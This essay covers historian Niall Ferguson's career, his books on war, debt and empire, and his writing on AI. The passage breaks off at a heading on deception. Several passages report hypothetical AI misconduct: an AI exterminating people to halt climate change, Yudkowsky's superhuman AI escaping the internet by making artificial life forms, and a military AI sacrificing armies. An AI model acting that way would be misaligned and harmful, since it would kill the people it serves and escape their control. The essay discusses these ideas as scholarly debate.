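# Niall Ferguson: career, books and writing on artificial intelligence

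## Education, university posts, journalism and advisory work

Sir Niall Ferguson, born in Glasgow in 1964, is a historian of finance and empire, a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University and a newspaper columnist. He is not a computer scientist, but he figures in the debate about AI because he argues from past wars, crashes and arms races and has a large readership. In April 2023 he wrote in a Bloomberg column that AI would harm people by manipulating them. In a 2026 paper for Hoover, he argued that the United States and China should respond to the AI race with an arms control agreement. Three terms are common in the debate. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, answer questions and code. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models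 at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at virtually every mental task.

Ferguson calls his approach applied history, meaning that he uses past cases and analogies to judge present policy choices. The historian Andrew Roberts, interviewing him for the Hoover Institution (2025), recalled his description of it as "illuminating contemporary problems with past experience derived from serious study". AI is difficult to study this way because an invention without precedent leaves the historian with few cases to compare. Ferguson partly concedes this in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (2026), where he wrote that no earlier innovation, from fire to the internet, had the potential to replace humans altogether. He used science fiction as his guide for that column instead.

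### From Glasgow to Stanford

Ferguson attended the Glasgow Academy and in 1981 won a demyship, a kind of scholarship, at Magdalen College, Oxford. He says he chose history over English literature because Tolstoy's closing pages on the nature of history struck him when he read *War and Peace* at school, and because he admired A. J. P. Taylor, the Oxford historian who became famous in Britain through television lectures and newspaper columns. The journalist Max Hastings quotes him as saying that he wanted to be the Taylor of his own day, and he seems to have pursued that aim in his later career.

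Ferguson took a first-class degree in 1985 and then spent two years in Hamburg and Berlin as a Hanseatic Scholar, according to an early notice from the Hoover Institution. He used his research in Germany for an Oxford doctorate, which he completed in 1989 under the historian Norman Stone. His thesis was on business and politics in Hamburg between 1914 and 1924, the decade in which the German mark lost its value. His first book, *Paper and Iron* (1995), covers the same subject over a longer period.

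Ferguson became a research fellow at Christ's College, Cambridge, in 1989, then a lecturer at Peterhouse, another Cambridge college. In 1992 he returned to Oxford as fellow and tutor in modern history at Jesus College, where he held that post until 2000, when the university made him Professor of Political and Financial History. The Berggruen Institute's *Niall Ferguson* lists these posts. He also spent a year as a Houblon-Norman Fellow at the Bank of England, where he worked on *The Cash Nexus* (2001).

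Ferguson moved to the United States in 2002 to take the Herzog Chair in Financial History at New York University's Stern School of Business, and went to Harvard two years later. The London School of Economics (LSE) page *Professor Niall Ferguson* lists him as Laurence A. Tisch Professor of History there from 2004 to 2016, with a second chair at Harvard Business School from 2006 to 2011. While at Harvard, he also held a visiting chair at LSE, the Philippe Roman professorship. LSE dates that visit to 2011–12, while Hoover and Ferguson himself give 2010–11. The earlier date is probably right, because Hoover published it only a few years later.

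At a conference in 2013, while he was at Harvard, Ferguson dismissed John Maynard Keynes's economic theories, arguing that Keynes had no concern for the future because he was gay and childless. Ferguson apologised, and *Historian Niall Ferguson Will Leave Harvard for Stanford* (Bernhard and Klein, 2015) reports that students had mixed feelings about the apology. When he announced his departure, the historian Charles Maier told the student reporters that many in the department had tried to persuade him to stay, and Alison Frank Johnson, another Harvard historian, called him "utterly irreplaceable".

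Ferguson next went to the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre on the Stanford campus with a second base in Washington. It began in 1919 with a $50,000 grant from Herbert Hoover, who later became president of the United States. The Stanford Review's *Niall Ferguson Joins Hoover Institution Full Time* put the number of its fellows at over 160. It keeps a large library and archive, but its purpose differs from that of a university department. The Hoover Institution's *Research Programs* describes that purpose as producing policy ideas on prosperity, national security and democratic governance. A senior fellow there can write full time and need not teach.

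Ferguson had been an adjunct fellow at the Hoover Institution since September 2003 and became a full-time fellow in July 2016. In a statement that Hoover published with its announcement, he gave two reasons for the move. He wanted to finish the second volume of his authorised life of Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, "rather more rapidly than the first", and he wanted "a closer view" of what was happening at Stanford and in Silicon Valley, which he found fascinating as an economic historian. He was still writing the Kissinger volume in 2025. Garton Ash (2026), also a historian, reported in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that in August 2026 a Stanford friend welcomed him to "the foothills of the singularity", and that local experts expected AI to be training its own successors within a couple of years.

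While holding the Hoover post, Ferguson was a visiting professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 2016 to 2021 and returned to LSE as a visitor in 2023–24. His time at Tsinghua is slightly relevant to his later writing on China.

### Newspapers and television

Ferguson has written for British papers since the mid-1980s, when he worked for *The Daily Telegraph* and reviewed books for the *Daily Mail*. On a trip to Berlin in mid-1989 he drafted a piece for a British newspaper under the working title "The Berlin Wall is Crumbling". The paper did not run it, and the Wall came down that November. In the early 2000s he wrote a weekly column for *The Sunday Telegraph* and the *Los Angeles Times*, which he gave up in 2007 to become a contributing editor of the *Financial Times*. He wrote regularly for *Newsweek* between 2008 and 2012.

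From 2015 to 2020, Ferguson's main outlet was a weekly column in *The Sunday Times*, which *The Boston Globe* and the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* also carried. It won him Columnist of the Year at the 2018 British Press Awards, according to *Niall Ferguson* by his agents, Knight Ayton. He then moved to Bloomberg Opinion. *About Niall*, on his website, gives 2022 as the start of that column, but this must be a mistake, because Roush's *Ferguson joins Bloomberg Opinion as a columnist* (2020) reported the appointment in May 2020, with a start date of 1 June. He stayed until 2024, so he wrote the April 2023 column on AI late in his time there.

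Since June 2024 he has been a columnist at *The Free Press*, the online publication founded by the journalist Bari Weiss. He also writes a monthly essay for *The Times* of London and publishes a newsletter, *Niall Ferguson's Time Machine*. Much of his recent writing is about AI. In July 2026 he and John-Clark Levin published *The Death of History*, an essay on AI and Holocaust denial, in *The Free Press*. The column on science fiction followed in August. In September, in *AIpocalypse Now*, he warned of an AI-enabled financial crisis, pandemic or even world war, and mocked AI companies' sudden agreement that they should slow down.

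Ferguson has called himself a supporter of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, and Axios' *Bari Weiss adds new podcasters and writers as CBS contributors* (2026) described him as a "conservative historian". Paramount, the parent company of the American network CBS, bought *The Free Press* in 2025, and Bari Weiss became editor-in-chief of CBS News. In January 2026 she named Ferguson as one of 19 contributors who would appear across the network's programmes.

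Television made him known outside universities. *Empire*, a six-part history of the British Empire, ran on Britain's Channel 4 in 2003. *American Colossus* followed in 2004 and *The War of the World* in 2006. *The Ascent of Money*, a history of finance, came out in 2008 and won the International Emmy for best documentary in 2009. He made *Civilization* in 2011, *China: Triumph and Turmoil* in 2012 and *Networld*, on the history of networks, in 2020. From 2006 he had his own production company in London, Chimerica Media. He also gave the BBC's annual Reith Lectures in 2012, on the rule of law.

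In a 2019 *Diary*, Ferguson explained that a series of his books, starting with *Empire*, began as television scripts, and that this had earned him the disdain of "a certain kind of academic prig". Their origin helps to explain why the books, like scripts, need a bold thesis and a run of vivid episodes. His current broadcasting is cheaper to make. On the Hoover Institution's videocast *GoodFellows*, he discusses the news with the economist John Cochrane and H. R. McMaster, a retired general and former national security adviser.

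### Advising investors and politicians

In 2007 GLG Partners, a British hedge fund manager, hired Ferguson as a consultant on geopolitical risk and how it affects investment decisions. He later founded Greenmantle, a New York advisory firm that provides economic and geopolitical analysis, and was its managing director by 2015, when Hoover announced his full-time post. He therefore has a commercial interest in being seen as a good judge of where states and markets are heading, which is also the subject of most of his columns.

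In 2000 Ferguson was a founding director of Boxmind, an educational technology company in Oxford. He helped to found Ualá, a financial technology firm in Latin America, and is a non-executive director of it. He has also sat on the board of Affiliated Managers Group, a global asset manager.

Ferguson advised John McCain's presidential campaign in 2008 and supported Mitt Romney's in 2012. In May 2010 Michael Gove, Britain's new education secretary, asked him to help develop a school history syllabus that would teach the subject as a connected narrative. He is also a trustee of the Centre for Policy Studies, a London think tank.

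### The Stanford emails and the University of Austin

In 2017 Ferguson proposed a series of public debates at Stanford with speakers from the left and right. He later said in Quillette's *A Cardinal Sin* (2021) that he had wanted to build bridges between Hoover and the university, and that the administration asked Michael McFaul, a political scientist and former ambassador to Russia, to lead the series with him. A student committee approved the speakers. The series, Cardinal Conversations, drew protests, especially over the invitation to Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his writing on race and intelligence.

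Ferguson resigned from the leadership of the series on 16 April 2018, after the provost, Persis Drell, learned of his emails to conservative students about the protests. The Stanford Daily's *Leaked emails show Hoover academic conspiring with College Republicans* (2018) reported that May that he had suggested "some opposition research" on a progressive student activist might be worthwhile. Reason (2018), a libertarian magazine, added that he had urged the students to "bury" and "intimidate" their opponents.

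In his *Sunday Times* column, Ferguson called the tone of the emails juvenile and jocular, and wrote that nobody had ever done any digging on the student. A critic writing in The Stanford Daily, in *Niall Ferguson's attack on free speech*, complained that Ferguson regretted only the publication of the emails. That is unfair, since he added in his statement to the same paper, "I also regret having written them." The critic had better grounds for objecting to the column, in which Ferguson partly blamed how "beleaguered" conservatives felt at universities.

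In 2021 Ferguson helped to found the University of Austin (UATX), a private liberal arts college in Texas. Its first president, Pano Kanelos, wrote in The Free Press that the project began with a small gathering that included Ferguson, Weiss and the technology investor Joe Lonsdale. Ferguson gave his own reasons in the Bloomberg Opinion article *I'm Helping to Start a New College Because Higher Ed Is Broken*. He objected to grade inflation, rising costs and corrupt admissions, but above all to the loss of academic freedom, with speakers disinvited and staff and students censoring themselves.

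The college won approval to grant degrees in late 2023 and admitted its first class in 2024. In a trustees' letter, UATX's *Strategic Vision and Plans for the Future* (2025), Ferguson and Lonsdale reported 18 new faculty members for that year and a fundraising high of $214 million. They hoped to grow the college at least fivefold.

People disagree about whether UATX has kept to its founding principle. In *They Wanted a University Without Cancel Culture. Then Dissenters Were Ousted*, Mandery (2026) reported for Politico that Lonsdale laid out a nationalist vision for the college at a staff meeting in April 2025. One former staff member took him to mean that anyone who disagreed should leave. The writer Michael Lind decided to resign. By Lind's account, Ferguson persuaded him to stay for a time by assuring him that UATX had a constitution that bound even the chairman of the board. The college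 later rewrote that constitution, and Lind left. The political scientist Daniel Drezner retells the story in *Surely THIS Bari Weiss/Niall Ferguson Venture Will Work!* as proof that the founders abandoned open inquiry. Drezner is open about his low opinion of Ferguson, and some of Mandery's sources were anonymous, but Lind spoke under his own name, and his account is the most revealing part of the report.

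The World Economic Forum's *Niall Ferguson* records that King Charles III knighted him in 2024 for services to literature. In late 2026 he remains the Milbank Family Senior Fellow at Hoover. His other academic post is senior faculty fellow of Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. UATX's *Niall Ferguson on Warfare and the Failings of Congress* (2026), a talk to undergraduates that April, lists both posts. When CBS News took him on in January 2026, it named him as a *Free Press* columnist, managing director of Greenmantle and a trustee of the University of Austin. The LSE visiting post no longer appears among his positions.

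## The main books: war, finance, empire and catastrophe

Ferguson has written more than a dozen books. The most relevant to his later writing on AI cover the causes of wars, the finances of great powers and the politics of disaster. He set out the method behind many of them in *Virtual History* (1997), a collection of essays he edited on counterfactual history, or reasoning about what would have happened if a past event had gone differently.

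### Counterfactuals and the war of 1914

Many historians regard this kind of reasoning as a parlour game. Ferguson replies that they use it themselves, because anyone who claims that one event caused another also claims that the second would not have happened without the first. He would rather make that claim openly. He also thinks counterfactuals protect historians from hindsight, because people in the past faced several possible futures and did not know which one would happen. To keep the exercise from turning into fiction, he proposed that historians examine only alternatives that people at the time demonstrably considered.

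In his own chapter, Ferguson asked what would have happened if Britain had stood aside in August 1914, and he gave a fuller answer in *The Pity of War* (1998). The question passes his test because, until the last few days, much of the British cabinet wanted to stay out. Ferguson argued that without British intervention Germany would have won the war on the continent. In his view, the Germans were fighting a preventive war and would have limited their demands if Britain stayed neutral. They would then have organised Europe into something like the European Union, without communism or Italian fascism. He thinks Germany would also have escaped Nazism, which he traces to the war and its aftermath. Britain would have kept its empire and its lead in world finance, and millions of people would have lived.

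Ferguson put much of the blame on Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, who left Berlin unsure whether Britain would fight. He also attacked what he called myths about the war, including the claims that Germany was unusually militarist and that the arms race before 1914 had become unaffordable. He argued that governments could have spent more on weapons and that only politics stopped them.

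Gerhard Weinberg, a German-born American historian, rejected the book's main argument in a review in 2000. He complained that Ferguson ignored *Weltpolitik*, the drive for world power that Kaiser Wilhelm II had pursued since 1897. Weinberg argued that if Germany had beaten France, it would have taken French colonies in Africa and Asia, changing the balance of power well beyond Europe. He also asked why Britain had brought so many of its own ships home to the North Sea if the German fleet posed no danger. He found the book an interesting provocation but was not persuaded by its history. The French historians Stéphane Audoin-Rouzeau and Annette Becker also doubted its method and conclusions, though they praised Ferguson for exposing the killing of prisoners of war, which earlier historians had neglected.

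The later steps of Ferguson's counterfactual are weaker than the early ones. British neutrality was a real possibility, and without British troops against it Germany would have been much more likely to defeat France. But the peaceful, democratic Europe that follows depends on how the Germans would have behaved after winning, and the best evidence counts against Ferguson. The war aims that the German chancellor's office drew up in September 1914 included a European customs union, but also annexations, a crushing indemnity for France and the reduction of Belgium to a vassal state. Ferguson replies that Germany would have demanded less if Britain had stayed out, which nobody can check.

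### Money, debt and the state

Ferguson's history of the Rothschild banking family, *The World's Banker* (1998), draws on original archival research and has a better reputation among historians. The Rothschild brothers ran banks in Frankfurt, London, Paris, Vienna and Naples, and together they built an international market in government bonds. In 1818 they arranged a loan to Prussia in sterling, with the interest payable in London, so that British investors could lend to a foreign king without currency risk. Governments had to borrow to fight wars, and the terms depended on how far such investors trusted them. Robert Skidelsky, the biographer of Keynes, called the work "a stupendous achievement", but Jeremy Wormell, a specialist in government debt, found "many errors" and thought it unsafe as a source on the debt markets.

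*The Cash Nexus* (2001) covers three centuries of the same relationship between money and power. Ferguson denied that money makes the world go round, arguing that war and politics did more to create financial institutions than the reverse. The strongest states combined a professional tax bureaucracy, a parliament, a national debt and a central bank. Britain had all four in the 18th century and France did not, which is why Britain could afford to fight a larger country.

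In *The Ascent of Money* (2008), Ferguson presented finance as a source of human progress that regularly breaks down. Its most topical idea was "Chimerica", his name for the arrangement by which China saved and the United States spent. He argued that Chinese savings kept credit cheap in America and so fed the boom in subprime mortgages, which went to people with poor credit. He warned that Americans were borrowing too much, but the book, which is often said to have predicted the financial crisis, came out in the autumn of 2008, more than a year after the crisis began.

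The crisis also led to his best-known quarrel, with the economist Paul Krugman. On 30 April 2009 the two sat on a panel in New York about the American economy. Ferguson argued that the Obama administration was issuing so many bonds to pay for its stimulus that interest rates would rise. Krugman replied that Ferguson was reviving 75-year-old fallacies. Krugman's view was that people in a slump want to save more than businesses want to invest, so a government can borrow the difference without driving up rates.

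Krugman was right. The interest rate on ten-year US Treasury bonds was a little over 3 per cent at the time of the panel and climbed towards 4 per cent that spring, which Ferguson took as support for his view. But by the middle of 2012 it had fallen below 1.5 per cent, although the deficits remained huge. Jonathan Portes, then director of Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, noted that year that the same had happened in Britain. Ferguson had also warned on television in February 2010 that the United States might follow Greece into default and civil disorder if rates rose. American interest costs did jump after 2022, but only after a pandemic and a burst of inflation, neither of which was part of his argument in 2009.

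Ferguson and Krugman fell out again in August 2012 over a *Newsweek* cover story in which Ferguson urged voters to replace Obama with Mitt Romney. Ferguson cited cost estimates from the Congressional Budget Office to suggest that Obama's health reform would add to the deficit. He had counted the cost of extending insurance but left out the taxes and savings that paid for it. Krugman demanded a correction. Ferguson answered with an article called "Paul Krugman Is Wrong", and in 2013 with a three-part attack on "Krugman and his acolytes".

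### Ferguson's Law

In *Ferguson's Law*, Ferguson (2025) turned his worry about debt into the general rule that a great power that spends more on servicing its debt than on defence risks losing that status. He credits the idea to a namesake, the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who warned in 1767 about governments that live on credit. The Hoover Institution states the law more strongly, saying that such a country does not remain a great power for very long.

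A government that keeps running deficits builds up debt, and its interest bill grows unless rates fall. It cannot stop paying interest without defaulting, and voters resent cuts to pensions and health care, so it spends less on the armed forces. Rivals notice, decide that aggression has become less risky, and challenge it.

By Ferguson's figures, US spending on net interest overtook defence spending in 2024, at 3.1 per cent of GDP against 3.0 per cent. The size of the gap depends on what one counts. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Explaining Federal Spending and Revenue* gives $881 billion for interest and $850 billion for defence. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) gives $949 billion and $826 billion, because it does not subtract interest that the government receives on other business and counts only the Department of Defense's military spending.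 Interest is higher on every measure, and the gap is growing. The CBO review gives $1,028 billion for interest and $868 billion for defence in 2025. The House Budget Committee (2026), citing the CBO's forecast, expects interest to be almost double defence spending by 2036.

The United States has therefore crossed Ferguson's threshold, but his own cases give mixed evidence on whether crossing it matters much. The Ottoman Empire fits well. In 1875 it spent 2.7 times as much on its debt as on its armed forces, and it defaulted that year. By 1881 European creditors controlled some of its main taxes. Habsburg Spain fits too. Interest on its long-term bonds took 52 per cent of Castile's revenue in 1667 and 87 per cent twenty years later.

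Britain does not fit the rule. Ferguson cites one set of estimates in which debt service took 42 per cent of British spending in 1739 and the army and navy took 39 per cent; by 1792 the figures were 55 and 37. Another set puts Britain within the limit until 1790, and he acknowledges the conflict. But he also writes that debt service took more than half of central government spending for almost the whole period from 1818 to 1854. Defence must then have taken less than half, so Britain was over the limit for a generation while it was becoming the strongest power in the world. Ferguson says this period has little to teach Washington because Britain was then expanding.

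France carried a similar debt burden in 1788 and collapsed. The difference, Ferguson explains, was that the French crown paid nearly two and a half percentage points more to borrow and its subjects would no longer tolerate its tax system. *The Cash Nexus* makes the same argument, which explains the outcome better than the debt ratio does.

Other cases also count against the law. The United States spent more on debt service than on its military in the 1920s, yet it was a superpower by 1945. Ferguson makes an exception for countries that cut their forces after a complete victory, which covers this case but also makes the law harder to refute. Imperial Germany spent only about a tenth as much on debt service as on its military for the twenty years before 1914, yet it collapsed in 1918. Every great power spent less on debt service than on its military in 1913. Ferguson concedes that sound finances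 did not make them any wiser, and that the fiscal strain of the arms race may have tempted three of them to risk war.

The parallel he takes most seriously is Britain between the wars. In 1933 it spent 5.5 per cent of GDP on interest and 2.4 per cent on defence, and it rearmed too late to deter Hitler. Britain also economised through arms control, accepting limits on its battleships and parity with the US Navy under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Ferguson warns in the paper that such agreements favour whichever side is willing to cheat, unless the other has the force to back them up, though a year later he recommended one with China.

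Another objection is that interest payments overtook defence spending more because the Cold War ended than because of the debt. Between the Cuban missile crisis and the fall of the Berlin Wall, the United States spent on average 1.8 per cent of GDP on interest and 6.4 per cent on defence. Since then, interest has risen by 1.3 percentage points and defence has fallen by 3.4.

The economist Dean Baker, in *Elite Historian Niall Ferguson Wants to Bring Back Tax Farming*, mocked the law by showing how easily a government could satisfy it. When he wrote, the US government could have done so by giving the Pentagon about another $100 billion a year, or by reclassifying roads and medical research as defence, as it did with the interstate highways in the 1950s. But a country that borrows to buy weapons adds to its debt even as its ratio improves. Fortune (2026) raised the same problem about a proposal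 to add half a trillion dollars to annual defence spending.

Baker also argued that bond markets were calm. Investors were lending to the US government for ten years at about 4.2 per cent, less than they had charged in the late 1990s, when the budget was in surplus. The most important objection to the law is that the United States borrows in dollars and can create them, so it can always pay its interest and nothing forces it to cut the army first. The states in Ferguson's worst cases had less freedom to do this. The Ottomans owed money to lenders in London and Paris, and when Spain tried to pay in debased copper coins, foreign creditors insisted on extra payment.

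Ferguson accepts that a state which controls its currency is better placed to manage its debt. In his account, British governments after 1945 used controls to hold interest rates down and let inflation erode the war debt. Britain kept spending more on defence than on debt service throughout the Cold War, but it had sterling crises in 1949, 1967 and 1976. CIMSEC's *The Financial Foundations of U.S. Hegemony*, which criticises the view that such states need not worry about deficits, describes the same problem. It argues that a country that depends on imports must either let its currency fall or restrict the movement of capital. Ferguson adds that inflation would help America less than it helped Britain. More than 40 per cent of Britain's debt between the wars had no repayment date, whereas American debt falls due in about six years on average, and lenders would then ask for higher rates.

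The objection therefore refutes the law as a prediction of ruin, but a government with its own currency still has to choose between inflation, higher taxes and lower spending. How hard that choice is depends on growth. Each year the ratio of debt to GDP rises by roughly the primary deficit (the deficit before interest, as a share of GDP), plus the existing ratio multiplied by the gap between the real interest rate and the real growth rate. Ferguson reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects those two rates to be almost equal, so the second term is close to zero. The CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2025) nevertheless shows debt rising from 100 to 118 per cent of GDP by 2035. Nearly all of that rise must come from primary deficits, which Congress could close. Baker thinks the problem is low taxes, since revenue in 2025 was heading for 17.1 per cent of GDP, compared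 with the 20.8 per cent the CBO forecast in 2009.

Ferguson doubts that Congress will reform pensions and health care, so he sees "a productivity miracle" as the only plausible way back within the limit. He regards AI as the main hope, at least for American public finances, and ends the paper by suggesting that the real contest of the coming decades may be "between artificial intelligence—and history".

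### Empire and its critics

*Empire* (2003) made Ferguson famous and drew criticism. In it he argued that Britain did more than any other power to modernise the world. He credited it with spreading free trade, the free movement of capital, the rule of law and, after it abolished slavery, free labour, and with paying for railways and telegraphs across the globe. The historian Bernard Porter, reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books*, called it a "panegyric to British colonialism".

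Ferguson replied by pointing Porter to the book's conclusion, where he had written that nobody would call the empire's record "unblemished" and that he had tried to show how often it betrayed its own ideal of liberty. He named slavery, transportation and the ethnic cleansing of indigenous peoples. This refutes the charge that he hid the crimes, but it doesn't settle whether he weighed them properly, because his verdict rests on another counterfactual. He wrote that the alternatives to British rule in the 20th century were the German and Japanese empires, which were "far worse".

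For much of the empire's history that is the wrong comparison. In 1800, Japanese rule was not the alternative to British rule in India. Asked in a 2011 interview about Africa without European rule, Ferguson said the idea that local rulers would have done better at economic development had no credibility, which is much more confident than the evidence allows. His comparison is also in tension with *The Pity of War*, in which he argues that a German empire in Europe would have been tolerable and that Britain was foolish to prevent it. He can reconcile the two books only by distinguishing the Kaiser's Germany from Hitler's.

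Jon Wilson, a historian of India at King's College London, called the television version "false and dangerous". His more useful criticism is that Ferguson never explained how Britain transformed the societies it ruled. Wilson argues that Ferguson showed little interest in Indians and so missed that they took up some British practices and rejected others.

In *Colossus* (2004), Ferguson applied the lesson to the United States, which he described as an empire in denial. He argued that it wanted to spread free markets and representative government but would not commit the soldiers, money or time. He had supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq and had called himself "a fully paid-up member of the neo-imperialist gang". The long occupation supported his doubts about American commitment more than his hopes for what an empire could do. Michael Lind accused him of alarmism about a world without American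 dominance and of a casual attitude to human life.

In *Civilization* (2011), Ferguson argued that a few small states in western Europe came to dominate the world after 1500 because of six "killer apps": competition, science, the rule of law, modern medicine, consumerism and the work ethic. He argued that other countries could copy them, and that China was doing so while the West lost its advantage. Noel Malcolm, an Oxford historian, warned that students would get "an odd idea" of historical argument from the book. Pankaj Mishra attacked it in the *London Review of Books*, and Ferguson threatened to sue for libel over what he took as an accusation of racism.

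### Kissinger, networks and disaster

Ferguson returned to archival work in *Kissinger, 1923–1968: The Idealist* (2015), for which Kissinger gave him access to his private papers. As its subtitle suggests, the book argues that the young Kissinger, whom most people think of as a cynical realist, had learned from Kant and from his Harvard mentor William Yandell Elliott to see politics as a matter of moral choice. Ferguson emphasizes what Kissinger called the problem of conjecture. A statesman who acts early against a threat can never prove that the action was necessary, but waiting for proof may leave it too late to act. Anyone who wants to restrain a new technology before it has done much harm faces the same difficulty.

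*The Economist*, which had found some of Ferguson's earlier work rushed, praised the book's "engrossing scholarship". The journalist Michael O'Donnell disputed its account of Kissinger's conduct before the 1968 election. The second volume has not appeared, and by late 2026 the publisher had announced no date. Ferguson has said he regrets not finishing it before Kissinger died in 2023. That volume must cover Kissinger's time in office, including the opening to China, the 1972 agreements that first limited the superpowers' long-range nuclear weapons, and détente, the easing of US-Soviet hostility in the 1970s.

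In *The Square and the Tower* (2017), Ferguson divided history between hierarchies, such as states and armies, and the looser networks through which people spread ideas. He thinks historians neglect networks because networks leave fewer archives. His main parallel is between the printing press and the internet. Reformers expected printing to unite Christians around the Bible, but more than a century of religious war followed in Europe. Ferguson expects similarly poor results from social media. The philosopher John Gray objected that the book mixed metaphor with "what purports to be a new science". That criticism doesn't undermine the parallel with printing, which depends very little on network theory.

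*Doom* (2021), which Ferguson wrote during the Covid-19 pandemic, is the book closest to his later writing on AI and includes a passage on the subject. He rejects the usual division between natural and man-made disasters, because the number of deaths from an earthquake or a virus depends on where people live, how they are connected and what officials do. He also resists blaming leaders for everything. He traces the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 to NASA's middle managers, who played down a risk that their engineers understood, and he sees something similar in the American public health agencies in 2020. Since nobody can predict which disaster will come next, he prefers fast reactions to elaborate plans for a disaster that may not happen.

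Damon Linker, in *The New York Times*, found the book often brilliant but complained of "perplexing lacunae". David Aaronovitch of *The Times* called its theory "nebulous". That criticism has some merit, because if almost every disaster is partly political, the claim does little to distinguish them. The point about middle managers is more precise, and an investigator can check it against the records of a particular failure.

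## AI as a manipulator of people: the 2023 Bloomberg column and its sequels

In *Doom*, Ferguson describes people telling a powerful AI to halt climate change, and the AI concluding that the best way to do so is to annihilate them. The AI acts without malice. It does what people asked, but they forgot to rule out killing them. Ferguson took the worry from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky's essay on the same danger prompted the Bloomberg column two years later.

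### How Ferguson came to AI

When Ferguson moved to California in 2016, he took part in a discussion with Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. As Ferguson remembers it, Altman assured the audience that self-driving vehicles would make every truck driver in America redundant within five years. Ferguson told the story in 2023 to mock the prediction, since the drivers were still at work. The episode helps to explain why he distrusts the industry's promises.

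Kissinger probably influenced Ferguson more. Kissinger's own interest in AI began by accident. In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), he recalled that he was about to skip a conference session in 2015 when the speaker began to describe a computer program that would soon challenge champions of the game Go. He warned that machines would make decisions that people could neither understand nor control, and that the Age of Reason might end as a result. But in a 2019 article with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at MIT, he wrote that trying to halt AI would "cede the future" to bolder people (quoted in Mind Matters, *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI*, 2019).

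The three men expanded the article into a book, *The Age of AI* (2021). The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) took its main warning to be that AI would challenge the primacy of human reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a reviewer for Issues in Science and Technology regretted the loss of the 2018 essay's darker tone, with its fear that AI would make bigger mistakes than people and make them faster. The book was more practical about weapons. Gizmodo quoted its proposal that the major powers compete "within a framework of verifiable limits" and tell each other in general terms what they are doing. Kissinger returned to this in October 2023, when he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison called in *Foreign Affairs* for American and Chinese talks on AI arms control. Kissinger died the next month. Ferguson wrote the foreword to his last book, *Genesis*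 (2024), written with Schmidt and Mundie. According to The Washington Times (2024), it urged humanity to prepare for no longer being in charge of the Earth.

Ferguson reviewed *The Age of AI* for the *Times Literary Supplement*, and the Dutch novelist Arnon Grunberg copied long extracts from the review into a blog post (Grunberg, in *Descartes*). Ferguson compared the book with Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), which had argued that a limited nuclear war was possible, and praised both for identifying a gap in American strategy. He thought the book said too little about surveillance, since AI would let governments watch everyone and take away the rights of people who misbehaved. He was most struck by AlphaZero, the chess program that taught itself to play in hours and won by sacrificing pieces that people consider vital, including its queen. He imagined a military version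 sacrificing whole armies in the same way, and doubted that dictatorships would keep humans in control of it. He ended by suggesting renaming AI "inhuman intelligence".

Grunberg reasonably objected that Ferguson had not explained why human intelligence was any more trustworthy, given how willingly 20th-century leaders sacrificed their own people. AlphaZero gave up its queen to win games, as a human grandmaster will. The danger in Ferguson's example comes from giving a machine command of an army with victory as its only goal.

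### The argument of the column

Bloomberg published *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* (Ferguson, 2023) on 9 April 2023. Its standfirst, quoted in the blog post *Will AI Be The Death Of Me?* (2023), said that the Cassandras had "a very good point". Ferguson began with an essay Yudkowsky had published in *Time* eleven days earlier. Yudkowsky expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die, because the AI would not do what people wanted or care about them. He thought it could get out of the internet by making artificial life forms. He wanted a complete worldwide moratorium.

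Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 15,000 others had just signed an open letter asking for much less, a six-month pause on models more powerful than the best then available. Ferguson understated the disagreement. He thought the only real difference was that Yudkowsky doubted governments could agree on regulation in six months, but Yudkowsky's main point was that nobody knew how to make such an AI care about people, a problem governments cannot solve by agreeing on rules.

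Ferguson then cited the history of arms control. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear research under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it and an arms race followed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons, came into force only in 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, but the Soviets continued their biological weapons programme. Ferguson concluded that a six-month pause would achieve little and that a total ban was about as likely to succeed as the Baruch Plan had been.

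The precedents support the first conclusion well, since even partial limits took decades, but they support the second less well. Ferguson pointed out that private companies do most AI research. They had produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022, compared with three from universities, and investors had put in $92 billion. "Good luck turning all that off," he wrote. But a government can order its own companies to stop, whereas Washington could not give that order to Soviet physicists. The nuclear comparison does apply to companies in a rival country, which are harder to stop.

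Yudkowsky's critics included Matt Parlmer, the founder of a machine-tool firm, who called him a cultist out of his depth and said that a shutdown would deprive sick people of new treatments. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, had used AI to make a children's book for his son and wanted people to keep experimenting. The economist Tyler Cowen made the best case, asking what the world would have learned from a six-month pause in social media in 2006, when its effects were far from obvious, and whether Chinese companies would join a pause now. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and an old friend of Ferguson's, had written a book in praise of AI, about half of it with AI. Ferguson summed up Hoffman's position as a request for trust, because restraining good developers would leave AI development to bad ones.

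Ferguson complained that AI's defenders all seemed to have money in it, and said he had "zero skin in this game". He wrote that he had no AI investments, that journalism was only his hobby, and that no AI could write a better life of Kissinger because many of the documents were not machine-readable. The contrast with Hoffman, who had backed OpenAI, is fair. But AI has since become part of the business of Greenmantle, Ferguson's advisory firm. By July 2026 its senior adviser for AI was John-Clark Levin, according to the author notes that he and Ferguson supplied for their essay that month. This doesn't prove that Ferguson stood to gain in 2023. His remark about the documents was weak because archivists can scan and transcribe them. He could also have been wrong about AI even with no financial interest in it, and he didn't answer Cowen's question about social media, which needed an answer whoever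 asked it.

### From extinction to deception

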